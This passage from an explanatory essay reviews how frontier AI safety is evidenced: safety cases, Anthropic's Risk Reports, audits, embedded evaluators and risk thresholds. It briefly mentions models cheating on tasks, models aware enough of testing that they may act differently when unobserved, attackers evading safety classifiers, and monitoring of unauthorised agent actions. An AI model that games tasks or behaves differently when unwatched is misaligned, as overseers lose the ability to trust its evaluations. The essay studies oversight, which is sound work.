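Either argument alone would be enough to support the claim. If A has an 80 per cent chance of being right and B has a 90 per cent chance, and their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 2 per cent. But both arguments assume that attackers are not much better at prompting than the testers. Attackers who are much better could get more practical help from the model and also evade the classifier. If there is a 10 per cent chance that such attackers exist, and both arguments fail when they do, the chance that both are wrong rises to about 12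 per cent. Listing the assumptions behind each argument helps reviewers find the ones that both depend on.

#### OpenAI's proposal

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally the documentation would amount to a full safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that such cases would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

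The documentation would cover three things: training the model to behave as intended, containing it, and monitoring it. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, sets out the procedure:

1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. Another staff member writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in it and assesses the risk independently.
3. The training team responds.
4. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
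5. If a new problem could invalidate the case, the company begins a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

Training would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. The Indian Express notes that the proposal covers only this stage of training, not the use or release of the finished model. In November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi wrote that fully implementing the September proposal would be a huge improvement on current practice but might still not be enough.

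#### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's Risk Reports have much the same purpose, although they cover a set of models at a given date instead of one training run. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes one every three to six months. For each kind of catastrophe it considers, Anthropic describes how the harm could happen, what its models can do and how they tend to behave, and which safeguards it has in place. It then assesses the remaining risk in absolute terms and explains whether the benefits justify it.

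Anthropic must also report where its safeguards changed or departed from what the previous report described. This rule is valuable because a safety case can become false without anyone editing it, for example if it relies on a classifier to protect users and the classifier later stops running.

When external review is compulsory, reviewers receive a version redacted only where the law requires it. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days on its reasoning, any disagreements they have, and whether the redactions were justified. They cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. They can publish their concerns, but not confidential details. These terms are stronger than those for METR's August review of the misalignment section, which Anthropic could have vetoed. The Trust can also ask for a review before a model crosses the automated-research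 threshold that makes review compulsory.

#### Arguing towards a chosen conclusion

A company that has spent heavily on a model will want to conclude that the model is safe. Its staff could choose the evidence that fits, write the claim narrowly enough to be true, and leave out awkward assumptions. A long, well-organised document might persuade readers more than the evidence justifies. Benchmarks at least have scoring rules that are set in advance.

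Supporters can reply that the structure of a safety case makes bias easier to find. If the case states that attackers are no better at prompting than the testers, a critic can challenge that claim directly. OpenAI's dissenting report and individual vetoes also give people inside the company a formal chance to disagree. External reviewers, whose careers don't depend on the launch, can add their own criticism.

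This reply is convincing only where critics have enough access, time and independence. OpenAI employs both the dissenter and everyone who can veto a run, and a dissenter who can't inspect the training data may have to argue from the same selected evidence as the authors. Companies could reduce the bias further by stating, before testing, which results would stop the run. That would make it much harder to adjust a safety case to justify a launch. Hong and colleagues similarly chose their main outcome in advance, so nobody could later present the better result on growing cells as the trial's main finding.

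### Audits and embedded evaluators

Auditors use non-public information to check whether a company's claims are true. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that published material can't establish enough trust, because many important details are confidential for good reasons. Scores based on public disclosure have the same limit. Auditors could inspect the model, the training process, computing use and decision records, and interview staff.

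Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. At AAL-1, which they describe as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine a particular system. At AAL-2, auditors use more private information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the organisation more broadly. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

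These levels describe how confident readers can be in the findings. Auditors could conclude with good confidence in an AAL-2 audit that a model is dangerous, and they could find no problems in an AAL-1 audit because they saw very little. So a company that advertised "AAL-2" as a safety rating would be misusing the scale.

Audits are also open to Goodhart's law, since a company that knows the checklist can prepare for it. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could become "a checkbox exercise". They want auditors to define their own metrics and criteria instead of only confirming the company's, and to protect those criteria against gaming. They also propose that findings expire when an important assumption no longer holds, because a model or its safeguards can change within days. Finally, they propose a separate body to audit the auditors, much as an American oversight board does for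 accounting firms.

Changing the criteria often, like replacing benchmark questions, would make results from different years hard to compare. Auditors could keep some checks constant and change the rest for each audit.

#### Evaluators inside the company

According to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Amodei called in September 2026 for companies to give embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's, so that the evaluators can verify whether the companies follow their safety practices and commitments. That month, OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the US House of Representatives that would make embedded evaluators compulsory for frontier developers.

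An embedded evaluator who is present every day could notice that staff had switched off a classifier or closed alerts without investigating them, while a visiting auditor might see only a tidy summary. But a company could place evaluators far from its riskiest projects, or choose a firm that wants its business. Anthropic announced the first partnership to embed evaluators, with the consulting company Accenture. NPR found that Accenture already worked with another part of Anthropic to promote business use of its AI tools. Neither company's press release addressed this possible conflict of interest. Anthropic's policy rules out reviewers of Risk Reports who have such conflicts, but the rule doesn't cover embedded evaluators.

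These arrangements are voluntary so far. Illinois will require audits by law starting in 2028, which should make it harder for a company to drop auditing when it becomes inconvenient. Requiring an audit doesn't determine how good the audit is or how safe the model must be.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy organisation, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find faults but can't change a company's behaviour by themselves. She called for measurement standards, ways to tell affected outsiders about failed checks, and an obligation to fix the faults evaluators find. This seems right, since auditors have little power over a company that may ignore their findings.

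### What evaluators themselves doubt

Outside evaluators often have little time or bargaining power. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that they often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the companies can almost dictate terms and that only a legal mandate would change this.

Independence is difficult even for careful organisations. METR doesn't take payment for its evaluations, but it has disclosed that free access to models gives it a reason to stay on good terms with developers, and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with developers' employees. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the assurance consultancy Adelard who has worked on nuclear safety, pointed out that people with the necessary expertise have probably met through work. Excluding everyone with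 a connection could leave independent auditors who miss important faults.

Some researchers also doubt the science of AI evaluation. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said that researchers haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively, and that systems with several interacting agents add many more sources of variation. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, warned that models are becoming so aware of their situation that developers are losing the ability to test them in settings where the models believe nobody is watching.

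Some evaluators still draw substantial conclusions. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat on a task, they are not doing so to pursue some very long-term goal. This claim is narrower than "the model is safe", but it concerns one of the most worrying ways a model could be dangerous.

### How much risk is acceptable

None of these four kinds of evidence sets a measurable standard of risk. There is no agreed limit on the rate of unauthorised actions by agents, and Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how much help to novices would be meaningful. Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry show that attackers won't become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't give a number. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors judge each company against regulations, best practice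 and its own policies, so an audit could confirm that a company had met a weak standard.

Aviation regulators expect a catastrophic failure of a system on a large aircraft to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Engineers argue that a system meets this standard by combining the failure rates of parts that they have tested and used for years. They can't show it by testing whole aircraft, because the rule of three would require about three billion flight hours without a failure. AI developers can't yet make the same kind of argument, because they don't have reliable failure rates for the parts of their safety cases, and a new model may fail in ways that earlier ones didn't.

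Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. As a modest first step, it could set a maximum rate of severe unauthorised actions per million monitored agent-hours. It could also set a minimum detection rate, which outsiders would check by replaying old incidents and adding new simulated ones. The limit on unauthorised actions would cover only known kinds of failure and would at first be partly a guess, but outsiders could tell whether a company had exceeded it.
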